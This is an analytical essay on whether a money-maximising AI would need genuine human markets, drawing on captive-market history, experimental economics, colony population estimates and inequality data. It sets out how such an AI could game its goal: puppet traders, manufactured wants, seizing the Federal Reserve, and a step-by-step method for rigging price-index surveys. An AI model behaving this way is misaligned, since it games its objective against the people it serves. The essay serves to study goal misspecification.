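Prisoners fared worse where their captors ran the shop. A New Zealand war history published online by NZETC describes prison canteens that accepted only "camp money" and exploited their monopoly, charging about a month's pay for a kilo of figs. Prisoners got better food by trading illicitly with guards and civilians.

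### Theresienstadt's money

Theresienstadt was a ghetto and camp in German-occupied Czechoslovakia where the Nazis imprisoned Jews, many of whom they later sent to death camps. It had a bank, banknotes, wages and shops. In *The German Reasons for Establishing a Bank in Ghetto Theresienstadt*, Shlain explains that the Germans wanted the ghetto to look like a normal town whose inhabitants still had their civil rights.

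The bank opened to the prisoners in May 1943. It deducted about half of each worker's wages for living expenses, put half of the rest into a savings account the worker could not withdraw from, and paid out the remainder in cash. A prisoner with a nominal wage of 400 crowns would have received about 100 in cash.

Prisoners had little to spend the money on. According to Shlain, the shops sold only inferior goods left over from what the Germans had confiscated from new arrivals, and the café served a dark liquid it called coffee or tea. Prisoners could also use the notes to pay for cultural events and the communal showers. The Sydney Jewish Museum adds that goods in the shops cost more than prisoners could afford and that the money never circulated. Many surviving notes are in nearly mint condition. The ghetto library asked for a deposit of 50 crowns, and by the end of the war it held more than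 200,000 crowns that borrowers hadn't bothered to collect.

The records, by contrast, were meticulous. Sixty officials kept more than 50,000 accounts, with entries every month. They prepared a monthly balance for the Germans, and an auditor came from Berlin to check the circulation of the notes. Every official tour of the ghetto began at the bank, where the director had to give a speech the Germans had dictated. Prisoners had to carry their savings books at all times in case a visitor asked about their savings. A propaganda film showed a cashier counting out banknotes to a client.

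Historians and curators describe the money somewhat differently. According to a catalogue note on Google Arts & Culture, it is unclear what the money could buy, if anything. Holem (2016), in *Featured Collection*, writes that people generally accept that the bank was a ploy, though its validity is "still somewhat contested". The showers and concert tickets are a reason not to call the notes completely useless, but there is strong evidence that they served mainly for display.

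On this evidence, a prisoner who wanted something more badly could seldom have changed its price or got it by offering more crowns. The other conditions were not met either. The Germans conscripted prisoners' labour and made those they deported surrender their notes and savings books to the bank.

The savings had been in the books for up to two years, but they could be spent only after the captors had lost control. After the liberation in May 1945, it emerged that a fund in Prague held large amounts of confiscated Jewish property, and the Czechoslovak authorities agreed to exchange money in the blocked accounts for real crowns. About 10,000 people who had remained in the camp received between 1,000 and 5,000 crowns each.

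Wages, shops, audited accounts and a functioning bank are therefore not enough to show that a market exists. In the prisoner-of-war camps Radford described, a man could check the notice board to find out what his treacle was worth.

### How few traders can find a price

The prison camps had at least a thousand people, but prices have also stabilised in laboratory markets with far fewer. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) gave students cards showing the most they could pay for an imaginary good, if they were buyers, or the least they could accept, if they were sellers. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders called out offers that anyone could accept, and they repeated the session several times with the same cards.

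Judging by the cards, his first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Supply would equal demand at $2.00, with six pairs trading. The average prices in the five rounds were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, with five to seven trades per round, so the traders got very close to $2.00 even though none of them could have calculated it.

This worked because people could turn down bad offers. In another test, Smith let only the sellers name prices. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 in the first round, above the predicted $2.25, and then saw others pay as little as $2.00. In later rounds they refused high offers, and the average price stayed below the prediction.

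Smith found that even four buyers and four sellers could be enough for a market to work, according to Econlib's *Experimental Economics*. In the model in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders* (Martinelli, Wang and Zheng, 2022), active trading always leads to a competitive outcome if and only if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. Nobody can then hold out for a price much better than the competitive one, because a rival will take the trade.

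The settlement's single seller is therefore a bigger problem than its size. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments in which prices still converged when traders knew everyone's values and costs, but consistently moved away from the competitive level when some traders had market power. The AI has as much market power as anyone could have. Smith also said his results required that traders don't collude and that everybody can see all bids, offers and trades. The AI could keep either condition from being met.

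### Random traders

A market can find a sensible price even if the traders aren't thinking. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) describes how he and Dan Gode discovered this while teaching a course on computerised trading. In one market, six student buyers and six student sellers traded by keyboard. Theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties.

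The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked their teachers, Gode and Sunder, to enter one too. The teachers' program chose prices at random. As a seller, it asked for any amount between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid any amount between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not try to get a good price. When 12 copies of it traded with one another, prices fluctuated more than they had among the students, but they still approached the predicted range.

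The traders also allocated the goods almost as well as possible. Allocative efficiency is the gain people get from trade as a share of the most they could get. Among the ten bread buyers, ignoring the cost of baking, the total gain is highest, at 34, when the loaves go to the people who value them at 10, 9, 8 and 7. If the six people who want a loaf at the decreed price of 5 draw lots, the average total is 30, or 88% of the maximum. If the AI picks four of the ten at random, the average is 22, or 65%. In the experiment, both the students and the random programs reached about 99%. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result but didn't find one.

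The ban on losses explains this. A random buyer who values a loaf at 2 tokens can never bid more than 2, so he can't outbid somebody who offers 6. The rule sorts the buyers without any of them having to think. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that when Gode and Sunder removed the rule, prices no longer converged and efficiency fell. Gode and Sunder concluded in 1993 that this kind of market is efficient largely because of its structure.

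Later researchers have criticised this conclusion. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that if supply and demand are not symmetrical, random traders' average price can be far from the predicted price. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the original results and finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

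Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, go further and deny that the random traders' prices converge at all. They found that the standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 for random traders, about five times the 1.70 for people.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to calling the ban on losses a budget rule. A market organiser can reasonably insist that a buyer has enough money to pay. But Gode and Sunder's rule stops a buyer from paying more than the good is worth to her, even if she has plenty of money. To enforce that, an organiser would have to find out what the good is worth to her and confiscate her spare cash. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes how sensible people behave and is not part of the market's structure.

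This objection seems right about ordinary markets, where nobody enforces such a rule and people have to protect themselves. But it doesn't help much against an AI that wants a market without people. The AI can write a value into each of 12 programs and forbid them to exceed it. Although the programs don't want anything, they will pass the price-setting test, because changing the value of one near the margin will change the price. They may also score 99% for efficiency.

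Efficiency always depends on the valuations somebody puts into the calculation. Smith's students didn't want his imaginary good either, and their valuations came from his cards. Sunder also points out that efficiency measures the total gain, not how people share it. If the AI sold each of the four loaves for the most its buyer would pay, efficiency would be 100% but the buyers would gain nothing.

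### Consumer choice and consumer sovereignty

Even people with real wants may have little influence over what an economy makes. They can have consumer choice, which is the ability to pick from what is on offer, without consumer sovereignty, which is the power to determine through their choices what producers go on to offer.

Suppose the AI bakes 50 white loaves and 50 rye loaves every day and lets the bakers choose which to buy. If most of them start to prefer rye, its price will rise and the price of white will fall, so the bakers do set prices. But if the AI keeps baking 50 of each, they have consumer choice without consumer sovereignty. We could test for sovereignty by changing what people want and checking whether the settlement produces something different the next week.

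Radford's fellow prisoners mostly failed this test. They could bid up the price of treacle, but the Red Cross didn't pack more in response. They had some sovereignty over services. One man, for instance, ran a coffee stall and hired others to gather fuel and stoke the fire. So a market can have meaningful prices even when somebody far away decides nearly everything people consume.

An AI that wanted its tokens to buy as much as possible might give the bakers some sovereignty. If they will work an extra hour for rye but not for white, it should bake rye. But it would follow their wants only as far as this got it more work or bread, and it would ignore any want that nobody could pay for.

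### When AI agents do the shopping

People can also lose influence over prices by delegating their purchases. The AI shopping agents that Hadfield and Koh describe can distort prices for everyone if they all misjudge what their owners want in the same direction.

Suppose each of the ten bread buyers has a shopping agent, and every agent overestimates the value of a loaf by 2 tokens. The price, which was between 6 and 7 tokens, rises to between 8 and 9. The same four people get bread, and the list of trades shows four willing purchases. But the buyer who values a loaf at 7 pays at least 8 and would have been better off without it.

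Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together prevent agents' mistakes from distorting prices. The market must be large enough that each consumer has little effect on it, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. A settlement of 100 people might fail the first condition. Even a large market would probably fail the second if one AI supplied everybody's agent, because the agents would share biases.

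Agents' mistakes don't always hurt buyers. If the agents all underestimate the value of a loaf by 2, the price falls to between 4 and 5, and the same four people get their bread for less. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. But this gives buyers little protection in a captive market, where the seller may also have built the agents and can choose which way they err.

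A 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh also describe, shows how far prices can drift from human wants. In it, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from ordinary ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero, although economic activity continues. The result is theoretical and depends on the machines being hard to tell apart, but it is an example of a market that stops serving consumers without anyone deciding that it should.

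### Manufactured wants

The AI could also let the bakers make their own buying decisions but change what they want. Suppose it makes them value tokens ten times as much as before. Each would give up only a tenth as many tokens for a loaf, so the keenest buyer would pay at most 1 token instead of 10, and the price would fall to between 0.6 and 0.7. At that price, the AI's hoard would be worth ten times as many loaves. The bakers would still haggle, and those whose limits were close to the market price would still affect it.

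Standard economics gives no grounds for objecting to this. According to its first welfare theorem, a competitive market leads, under certain conditions, to an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem takes people's preferences as given, wherever they came from, and measures the outcome by how well it satisfies them.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that very capable AI makes this assumption untenable. He holds that satisfying a preference somebody else has induced does not benefit a person as much as satisfying one they formed themselves. He also separates the chooser from the person whose welfare is at stake. If U is the objective an AI delegate pursues and W is the welfare of the person it acts for, the gap between them is

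D = U − W.

The shopping agents that overvalued bread had such a gap. If the AI has taught a baker to love tokens, there is no such gap to measure, because he chooses for himself, without a delegate, and gets what he wants.

In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, Perrier (2026) calls this problem the manipulation externality. An externality is an effect on somebody that the price doesn't take into account, such as smoke from a factory. We can ask the factory's neighbours how much they dislike the smoke. But an AI that changes people's preferences also changes their answers, so we can't measure the harm just by asking them.

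Perrier treats a change of mind as benign, rather than as manipulation, if it comes from a person's own learning or from public information. When the prisoners learned to make drink from raisins, their change of mind would count as benign, even though the new recipe changed the price of dried fruit. An AI that spread the same recipe because it owned all the raisins would be a harder case, because the information would be true and useful but the AI would have chosen it for its effect on the price.

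His work does not make such cases easy to detect. He proves that a version of the first theorem still holds if somebody prices, assigns or governs these effects on people's autonomy, or holds them fixed. The proof gives conditions under which a market's results deserve our trust, but an investigator would still have to check that those conditions are met. For manufactured wants, this means finding out what the bakers would have wanted if the AI had left them alone. Old shopping receipts might help with a baker who arrived as an adult, but there are none for a baker who was born in the settlement.

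## How few people, and how little welfare, a captive market needs

A captive market needs very few people if it doesn't have to outlast the adults in it. A trade takes two people, or one if the AI is the other party, or none if puppets count. A price that responds to what people want takes a handful, since Smith's student markets could work with four buyers and four sellers. A market that has to last for generations also needs people to have children, and published estimates of how many people a lasting colony needs range from 22 to 44,000.

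Even 44,000 people would be only about one in 190,000 of those alive today. If the AI needed a permanent human market and relied on the most cautious estimate, more than 99.999% of humanity would still be of no use to it.

### How many people a lasting population needs

Most of the estimates come from people who plan space colonies. Their problem resembles the AI's, because a sealed ship can't recruit anybody on the way. *World ships* (2020) collects seven such estimates and reports that planners wouldn't need to select settlers for their genes.

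The lowest figure in the table below comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), which simulated a colony week by week. The paper also cites a figure by Impey. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) estimated the minimum crew for a voyage to Proxima Centauri b, then the nearest known planet outside the solar system, and compared their result with earlier estimates by John Moore and Cameron Smith.

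| Estimate | People at the start | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mars simulation | 22 | 28 years, with at least 10 people throughout |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years, with controlled births and no inbreeding |
| Moore | 150–180 | young, childless couples who have children late |
| Impey | at least 5,000 | long-term survival away from Earth |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | five generations, with genetic diversity preserved |

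The simulation covered only 28 years, about one generation, so the figure of 22 is little evidence of how many people a colony needs to last for several generations. Colonies that began with 10 people spent long periods below 10, while those that began with 22 stayed above 10. Only settlers with an "agreeable" personality survived the full run, probably because the modellers had made them the best at coping with stress.

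Marin and Beluffi's program simulates a ship's population year by year. It removes people who die, pairs men and women of the permitted ages at random, and checks whether each couple is fertile and unrelated. Chance then determines whether they conceive. The ship holds 500 people. Women may have three children each on average while the population is below 450. Once it reaches 450, no new pregnancies may begin until enough people die. A disaster in year 2500 kills 30% of the people aboard.

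Marin and Beluffi simulated 100 voyages for each crew size. About half the voyages that began with 50 people succeeded, as did 94% to 98% of those that began with 68 or slightly more, and all of those that began with 98. But 100 successes don't prove that a crew of 98 is safe. If each voyage had a 3% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs would still be about 5%. The program also leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of genes, so they call 98 a lower limit.

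The results depend heavily on the rules about births. With women limited to an average of two children regardless of conditions, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 died out around year 1,300. Two children per woman can't replace two parents if some people are infertile or die young. A crew of 98 that adjusts its birth rate can therefore outlast a crew of 14,000 that doesn't.

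Demographers usually put the replacement rate at 2.1 children per woman. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, doubt that this is enough for a small population, because it ignores random variation in how many children people have. The sex ratio also varies by chance. If a population consists of two couples who have four children between them, there is a one in eight chance that all four children are the same sex, in which case the population dies out with them. Such variation averages out in a population the size of a city.

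Inbreeding sets another limit. Conservation biologists work with the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount, since some people have no children and others have many. After t generations, the share of variation left is

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ.

A population with N at 50 loses 1% of its genetic variation each generation and has about 37% left after 100 generations, compared with about 90% when N is 500. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes a rule from 1980 that sets a minimum N of 50 to avoid the harms of inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the ability to adapt. Some biologists want to double both numbers, and others think the old ones are sufficient.

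*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of Neanderthal extinction, suggests that a population starting with 100 people could survive. It simulated starting populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. When inbreeding was as harmful as researchers have observed in modern humans, only the population of 50 was at risk of extinction from inbreeding and chance alone.

A small group may also have too few working hours to survive. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours settlers have. If an oven takes 1,000 hours to build, a hundred people sharing it would each work 10 hours, but two people would each work 500. Although this limit matters a great deal on Mars, it would matter very little in a settlement where the AI supplied equipment such as ovens.

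The AI could relax the genetic limits too. *HERITAGE* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulation Marin and Beluffi used, mentions banks of frozen embryos that machines could raise at the end of a voyage. An AI with such a bank could keep two bakers at a time. It could also choose everyone's partners, and it would have to control this more tightly the fewer people it kept. Breeders of laboratory animals can maintain a colony's diversity with half as many pairs if they plan every mating, according to Marin and Beluffi, who consider this morally questionable for people.

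### How poor a ruler can keep everyone else

The AI must also decide how much to leave people to live on. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) develops a way to measure how close past rulers came to taking everything they could. The method starts by working out the greatest inequality possible in a society where everyone has enough to survive.

They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0% if everyone has the same income and approaches 100% if one person in a large population gets it all. Suppose an elite makes up a fraction ε of the population, and everyone else lives at subsistence. Let a be the mean income divided by subsistence. Ordinary people then make up 1 − ε of the population and receive (1 − ε)/a of the income, and the elite gets the rest. With only two classes, the Gini coefficient is the elite's share of income minus its share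 of the population:

G = 1 − (1 − ε)/a − ε = (1 − ε) × (a − 1)/a.

For a tiny elite, ε is close to zero, so the limit is roughly

(a − 1)/a.

Milanovic and colleagues call this limit the inequality possibility frontier. In their example, 99 people live on 10 units each, the least they can survive on, and one person takes the rest. If the total is 1,050 units, the Gini coefficient is only 4.7%, because there is little left to take. If the total is 2,000, it is 49.5%.

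The 100 bakers make 300 loaves a day and need 200, so a is 1.5 and the limit is about 33%. Now suppose the AI builds machines that bake another three million loaves a day, all for itself. That raises a to about 15,000 and the limit to more than 99.9%. (Both limits are about one percentage point too high, because the AI is one participant in 101 and not a vanishingly small share.)

The bakers live on two loaves a day in both cases. If the AI gave each of them 30 instead, it would still keep 99.9% of the bread. Once the AI is this rich, the Gini coefficient is almost the same whether the bakers are hungry or have more food than they can eat.

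The frontier is more informative about poorer societies. Milanovic and colleagues estimated inequality in 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947, mostly from tables of social classes and their incomes. They divided each society's Gini coefficient by the limit the frontier sets for it to get an extraction ratio.

| Society | Mean income ÷ subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Actual Gini | Extraction ratio |
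|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1914 | 1.5 | 34% | 33% | 97% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 43% | 49% | 113% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 67% | 32% | 48% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 85% | 61% | 72% |
| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 99% | 40% | 40% |

Kenya in 1914 had the same ratio of income to subsistence as the settlement, and its elite took nearly everything it could. The average extraction ratio across the 28 societies was 77%, compared with 44% for the modern countries on roughly the same territories.

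Much of this fall occurred because higher incomes raised the limit, while the average Gini coefficient only fell from 46% to 41%. It is therefore weak evidence that rulers become less greedy as societies get richer. Ordinary people shared in the growth, but they did much of the work that produced it, and many of them could strike, vote or move. The bakers produce one loaf in every 10,000 once the machines are running, so they have very little to bargain with.

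Four of the societies, all colonies according to Milanovic and colleagues, were at or above the limit, which should be impossible. The estimates may be wrong, but in Mughal India and New Spain part of the population may have been dying of hunger, lack of shelter, or exhaustion from forced labour. The subsistence floor is what a population needs to sustain itself, so if the AI can replace bakers cheaply, it can let some of them fall below that floor.

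### What 1,000 people cost

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. The line reflects what the poorest countries consider enough for basic food, clothing and shelter. The World Bank rounded it from $3.04, the median of 23 low-income countries' own poverty lines.

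Keeping 1,000 people at this line costs

1,000 × $3.00 × 365 = $1.095 million a year.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects 2026 world output at $222.8 trillion with the same kind of price adjustment, or $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. The settlement would therefore cost about five billionths of world output by the first measure and nine billionths by the second. Inflation since 2021 would add perhaps a fifth to the cost. The output figure should still be about right, since ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports an October forecast of 3.1% growth, the same as in April.

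| People | Yearly cost at the extreme poverty line | Yearly cost at the world's average output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | $107,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | $27 million |
| 44,000 | $48 million | $1.2 billion |

The AI could keep people below the poverty line. About 838 million lived below it in 2022. Milanovic and colleagues assume a subsistence minimum of $300 a year in 1990 prices, or about $1.70 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for US inflation.

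But $3.00 buys what it does partly because billions of other people make cloth, medicine and fertiliser. A sealed village of 1,000 couldn't make its own antibiotics at that price, so the AI would have to supply them and also pay to keep the village sealed. These costs could make the bill several times larger and still leave it small.

### What would make the AI pay for more

How much the AI would spend on people beyond keeping them alive depends on which of the four readings of "more money" it pursues.

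| What the AI counts | Fewest people | The least they must have |
|---|---|---|
| Units of money | none | nothing |
| Value at the latest price | none with puppets, otherwise one seller | enough to survive until the next sale |
| What the hoard would really buy | none if machines may sell, otherwise one seller with something to spare | enough to produce the largest surplus |
| Hours that free people would willingly work | one | the standard of living b, even if they refuse to work |

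Only the last reading guarantees anybody a decent life, and only if the designers set b high enough.

When people lived tolerably in real captive markets, it was usually because of something the controller didn't control. Coal miners could move to another mine, and Radford's fellow prisoners received Red Cross parcels. A sealed settlement run by an AI would have no other employer and no outside aid, so people there would live tolerably only if the AI had its own reasons to be generous.

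Productivity is one reason to give people more than they need to survive, if the AI cares what its tokens will actually buy. A baker on two loaves a day survives but may be too tired to work well. Suppose better food has the following effect.

| Loaves a baker eats | Loaves the baker makes | Loaves left for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

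The AI keeps the most bread if it feeds each baker two and a half loaves, because beyond that point each extra loaf eaten adds less than a loaf to what the baker makes. The bakers would like to eat four loaves each and could easily make that many, but the AI would have less bread left if it let them. The same calculation applies to medicine, schooling and rest.

If an AI needs prices to respond to what people want, it has to leave people with choices to make. A baker who has two loaves and needs two can't spare either, and one who has none will pay everything he owns for food. Prices in a settlement of such people would reflect only their hunger. If they each had a third loaf, they could choose between bread and rest, or between rye and white. They would also need to be healthy enough to work and educated enough to compare offers. But these conditions need to hold only for people whose choices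 can affect the price, and two buyers may be enough.

Resistance can also raise living standards. Milanovic and colleagues name rebellion and the cost of policing among the reasons elites don't take the whole surplus. Suppose the bakers will riot unless they each get another half a loaf, or 50 loaves a day in total. If guards would require 60 loaves a day, the AI should give in, but if they would require only 5, it should hire them. Past rulers had to feed their soldiers and worry about whose side they would take. Machine guards need no food, and the AI can design them to obey, so the threat of rebellion would probably protect the bakers less than it protected peasants.

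The remaining pressure on the AI's surplus comes from children, whom the example has left out so far. Suppose each person spends 15 years as a child, eating one loaf a day, and then 45 years as a baker. To keep 100 bakers at work, the settlement needs about 33 children, who eat about 33 loaves a day. This reduces the AI's surplus from 100 loaves a day to about 67.

This gives the AI a reason to pay for health care. If doctors could extend a baker's working life to 90 years, the settlement would need only about 17 children, and the AI would gain roughly 16 loaves a day. It should be willing to spend up to that much on medicine.

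People who are hungry or see no future for children may also decide not to have any. In the most hopeful version of the argument, the AI responds by improving their lives. But it could also force them to have children, or use the frozen embryos. Falling births help the bakers only if treating them well is the cheapest way to get more babies.

### If decent treatment is so cheap

One possible reason for hope is that the extra cost of treating people decently, rather than just keeping them alive, would be negligible for an AI that owned most of the world. Raising 1,000 people from the poverty line to the world's average output per person would take about $26 million a year, or roughly a ten-millionth of world output.

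*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers a similar hope. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he has a reason to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 things, he could buy only about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

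The comparison doesn't fit a money-maximiser perfectly, because an AI that needs human customers has a reason to keep them alive, and so to provide the first two loaves. But it has to weigh each further loaf against the best other use of the same flour, energy and space. If a third loaf adds nothing to its score, the AI will decide against the baker whenever another use adds even slightly to it.

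An AI that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky accepts that the energy needed is small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, could keep all of humanity alive "if Something wanted to do that to us". The disagreement is therefore about whether such an AI would care about people at all. A pure money-maximiser by definition would not, though an AI produced by real training might have a messier set of goals.

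### Comfort without freedom

Suppose the AI is generous, and every baker has good food, a warm house and a doctor. Those comforts would have value, and many of the 838 million people in extreme poverty might gladly change places with the bakers.

An AI that readily gives people more bread might still refuse them freedom, because it could lose far more by granting it. An extra loaf takes only one loaf from the AI. But a baker who is free to trade could sell a token at its true price and wipe out nearly all the marked value of the hoard, and a baker who is free to leave takes the AI's surplus with him.

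The bakers' comfort lasts only as long as the AI calculates that it is worthwhile, and without freedom they can't do anything if that changes. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of finding a cheaper substitute for them, they have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

People also disagree about how well a comfortable captive's life goes while it lasts. If welfare consists of feeling happy, a happy baker is doing well. He may also be doing well if it consists of getting what he wants, although the AI may have chosen those wants. Some philosophers also count knowledge, achievement and control over one's own life, and on that view the baker is missing a great deal. He can't choose where to live, and perhaps not whom to have children with. He may not know that his wages and the prices he pays are for show. Philosophers in the republican tradition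 hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

Interviewing the bakers wouldn't resolve this if the AI has shaped their answers. If their happiness is real, and happiness is all that matters, the settlement might be a good place to live, but it has room for only 1,000 people. If the AI has used the rest of the Earth for ovens and memory, more than eight billion others have died, and the descendants they might have had will never be born.

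## Can the goal be worded so that a sham market does not count?

Designers who foresaw a sham market could reword the goal before switching the AI on. The defender of the money goal in the 2008 thread tried this several times. The table below goes further, with each row tightening the wording of the one above it. The middle column gives the easiest way for a capable AI to satisfy each version.

| What the AI must maximise | Cheapest way to satisfy it | What people are left with |
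|---|---|---|
| Dollars issued by the Federal Reserve | Take over the Federal Reserve and have it issue them | Nothing, unless the definition requires a human board |
| Dollars adjusted for inflation | Take over the price index too | Nothing |
| Dollars valued only by trades between independent parties | Build two machines, one of which craves dollars, release them and let them trade once | Nothing |
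| Goods the dollars would really buy | Buy from machines | Nothing |
| Goods they would buy from living humans | Give one captive machine-made goods to sell back | Survival, for one person |
| Goods they would buy from humans free to refuse | Make the same deal with one free person | The minimum standard of living the designers set, for one person |

Fair-value and related-party rules would disqualify Alice and Bob, the AI's puppets, from setting the price in the third row. But the AI can build two machines, program one to value tokens highly, and then permanently give up control of both. If that machine gives three loaves to the other for a millionth of a token, two independent parties have agreed on a price that makes the AI's trillion tokens worth three million trillion loaves.

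In the last two rows, the AI uses a person to sell it goods that its own machines made. Suppose the machines bake three million loaves a day. Each morning the AI gives all of them to one baker, then buys them back for tokens. It has then bought three million loaves from a living human, though he baked none of them. A free person would accept the same deal, since he could never eat that much bread. To rule this out, the designers have to require that the goods be the seller's own work, and to protect more than one person, they have to make the score rise with the number of sellers. The score is then close to a count of the hours that free people would willingly work.

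### How to cheat a price index

Inflation adjustment sounds like the most practical of these repairs, because governments already publish the figures. Let M be the number of tokens the AI holds and P a price index that starts at 1. The AI's score is then

real value = M ÷ P.

The AI can raise its score by getting more tokens or by lowering P. To calculate P, a statistical office chooses a basket of goods, weights each good by how much people spend on it, collects prices from a sample of shops, and combines the results. The AI could interfere with any of these steps.

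The sample is small. IMF's *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice* recommends eight to ten prices for each narrow group of products. It generally favours combining them with the Jevons formula, which is the geometric mean of the price changes:

P = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

Each r is a new price divided by the old one. British statisticians used this formula for more than 60% of the items in their consumer price index, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Elementary aggregate formula description action 2* (2016).

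Suppose surveyors visit ten stalls that all sell bread at one token a loaf. On the day of the survey, the AI has one stall stock only one loaf, priced at a millionth of a token. P falls to about 0.25, so the AI's measured wealth quadruples, even though bread still costs one token at the other nine stalls. If the stall gives its loaf away, one r is zero, so P is zero and the AI's measured wealth is a trillion divided by zero, which is undefined.

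The IMF manual warns that a single zero makes the whole mean zero, and suggests that statisticians may need to limit each r to between, say, 0.1 and 10. With that limit, one cheap stall raises the AI's measured wealth by only 26%, but ten cheap stalls multiply it by ten. If the office compares each month's prices with those of the month before, the AI can do this every month. After a year, its measured wealth would be a trillion times greater, and it would have achieved this by giving up ten loaves a month.

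The AI could also change the basket. Suppose bread doubles in price while recorded songs fall to a tenth of their old price. If the bakers spend half their tokens on each, a simple weighted average gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, a rise of 5%. If the AI first makes them spend 90% of their tokens on songs, and the office updates its weights, the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29, so the official cost of living falls by 71% even though bread has doubled in price.

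### Goods that no longer exist

Suppose the bakers spend half their tokens on bread and half on medicine, and the AI stops making medicine. The surveyors then have no medicine price to record. If they leave medicine out, they in effect assume that its price moved in line with everything else. If they carry forward its last price, they assume that it didn't change, which is acceptable only for a very short time, according to the IMF manual. If bread still costs one token, both methods leave P at 1, so the index shows no rise in the bakers' cost of living even though they have lost all their medicine.

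Economists faced this problem in 2020, when lockdowns made restaurant meals and flights unavailable. Diewert and Fox (2020), in *Measuring Real Consumption and CPI Bias under Lockdown Conditions*, argue that the usual methods understate the rise in the cost of living. They prefer to give a missing good its reservation price, the price at which people would choose to buy none of it. This price is higher for goods that people miss more.

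Suppose the reservation price of medicine is nine times its old price. The old basket now costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 times as much as before. The basket people buy now contains only bread, and its cost hasn't changed. Diewert and Fox favour the geometric mean of these two ratios, 5 and 1, which is √5, or about 2.24. By this measure, the AI's tokens have lost more than half their value, so the AI has a reason to keep making medicine. But surveyors can't observe a reservation price in a shop, so the designers would have to estimate it by finding out how much the bakers miss their medicine, which is a question about the bakers' welfare.

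Real price indexes also depend on whether someone can collect the prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no data for its consumer price index from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because the government had shut down. It carried old prices forward for October. As Haver Analytics explains, most prices caught up when collection resumed in November, but rents did not. The Bureau surveys a different sixth of its homes each month and converts their six-month rent change into a monthly one. The homes surveyed in November therefore added only one month of rent growth, and October's growth stayed at zero. The gap affected the rent index again in April 2026, when the homes missed in October were due for their next survey.

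The think tank CEPR stressed that this lowered measured inflation through missing data, not manipulation of the index. A money-maximiser could get a similar result on purpose by keeping the surveyors at home whenever prices rose. If it controlled the office, it could skip the survey and publish any number it liked.

### Why the repairs end up describing people

The first four repairs in the table concern only money and markets, and none of them gives the AI a reason to keep anyone alive. People survive only once the goal mentions humans, and their lives are tolerable only once it also mentions freedom and specifies what a free person must have. To improve on that, the designers would have to require that sellers know what they are agreeing to and that the AI hasn't manufactured their wants. If the designers could define all that, they could tell the AI to provide it without mentioning money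 in the goal.

One possible counterexample is a change to the goal that removes a motive to cheat without mentioning people. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes such a goal and credits the idea to Chris Olah. An AI might maximise its reward but ignore any effect its actions have through the program that calculates the reward, so it would gain nothing by rewriting that program.

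A money-maximiser of this kind would treat P as fixed, so it would have no reason to interfere with the surveyors. But it would also ignore any inflation it caused and count printing another trillion tokens as pure profit. The designers could ban printing as well. The index would then be safe from tampering and the currency would be scarce, but the AI could still buy everything from machines, so the bakers would not be protected.

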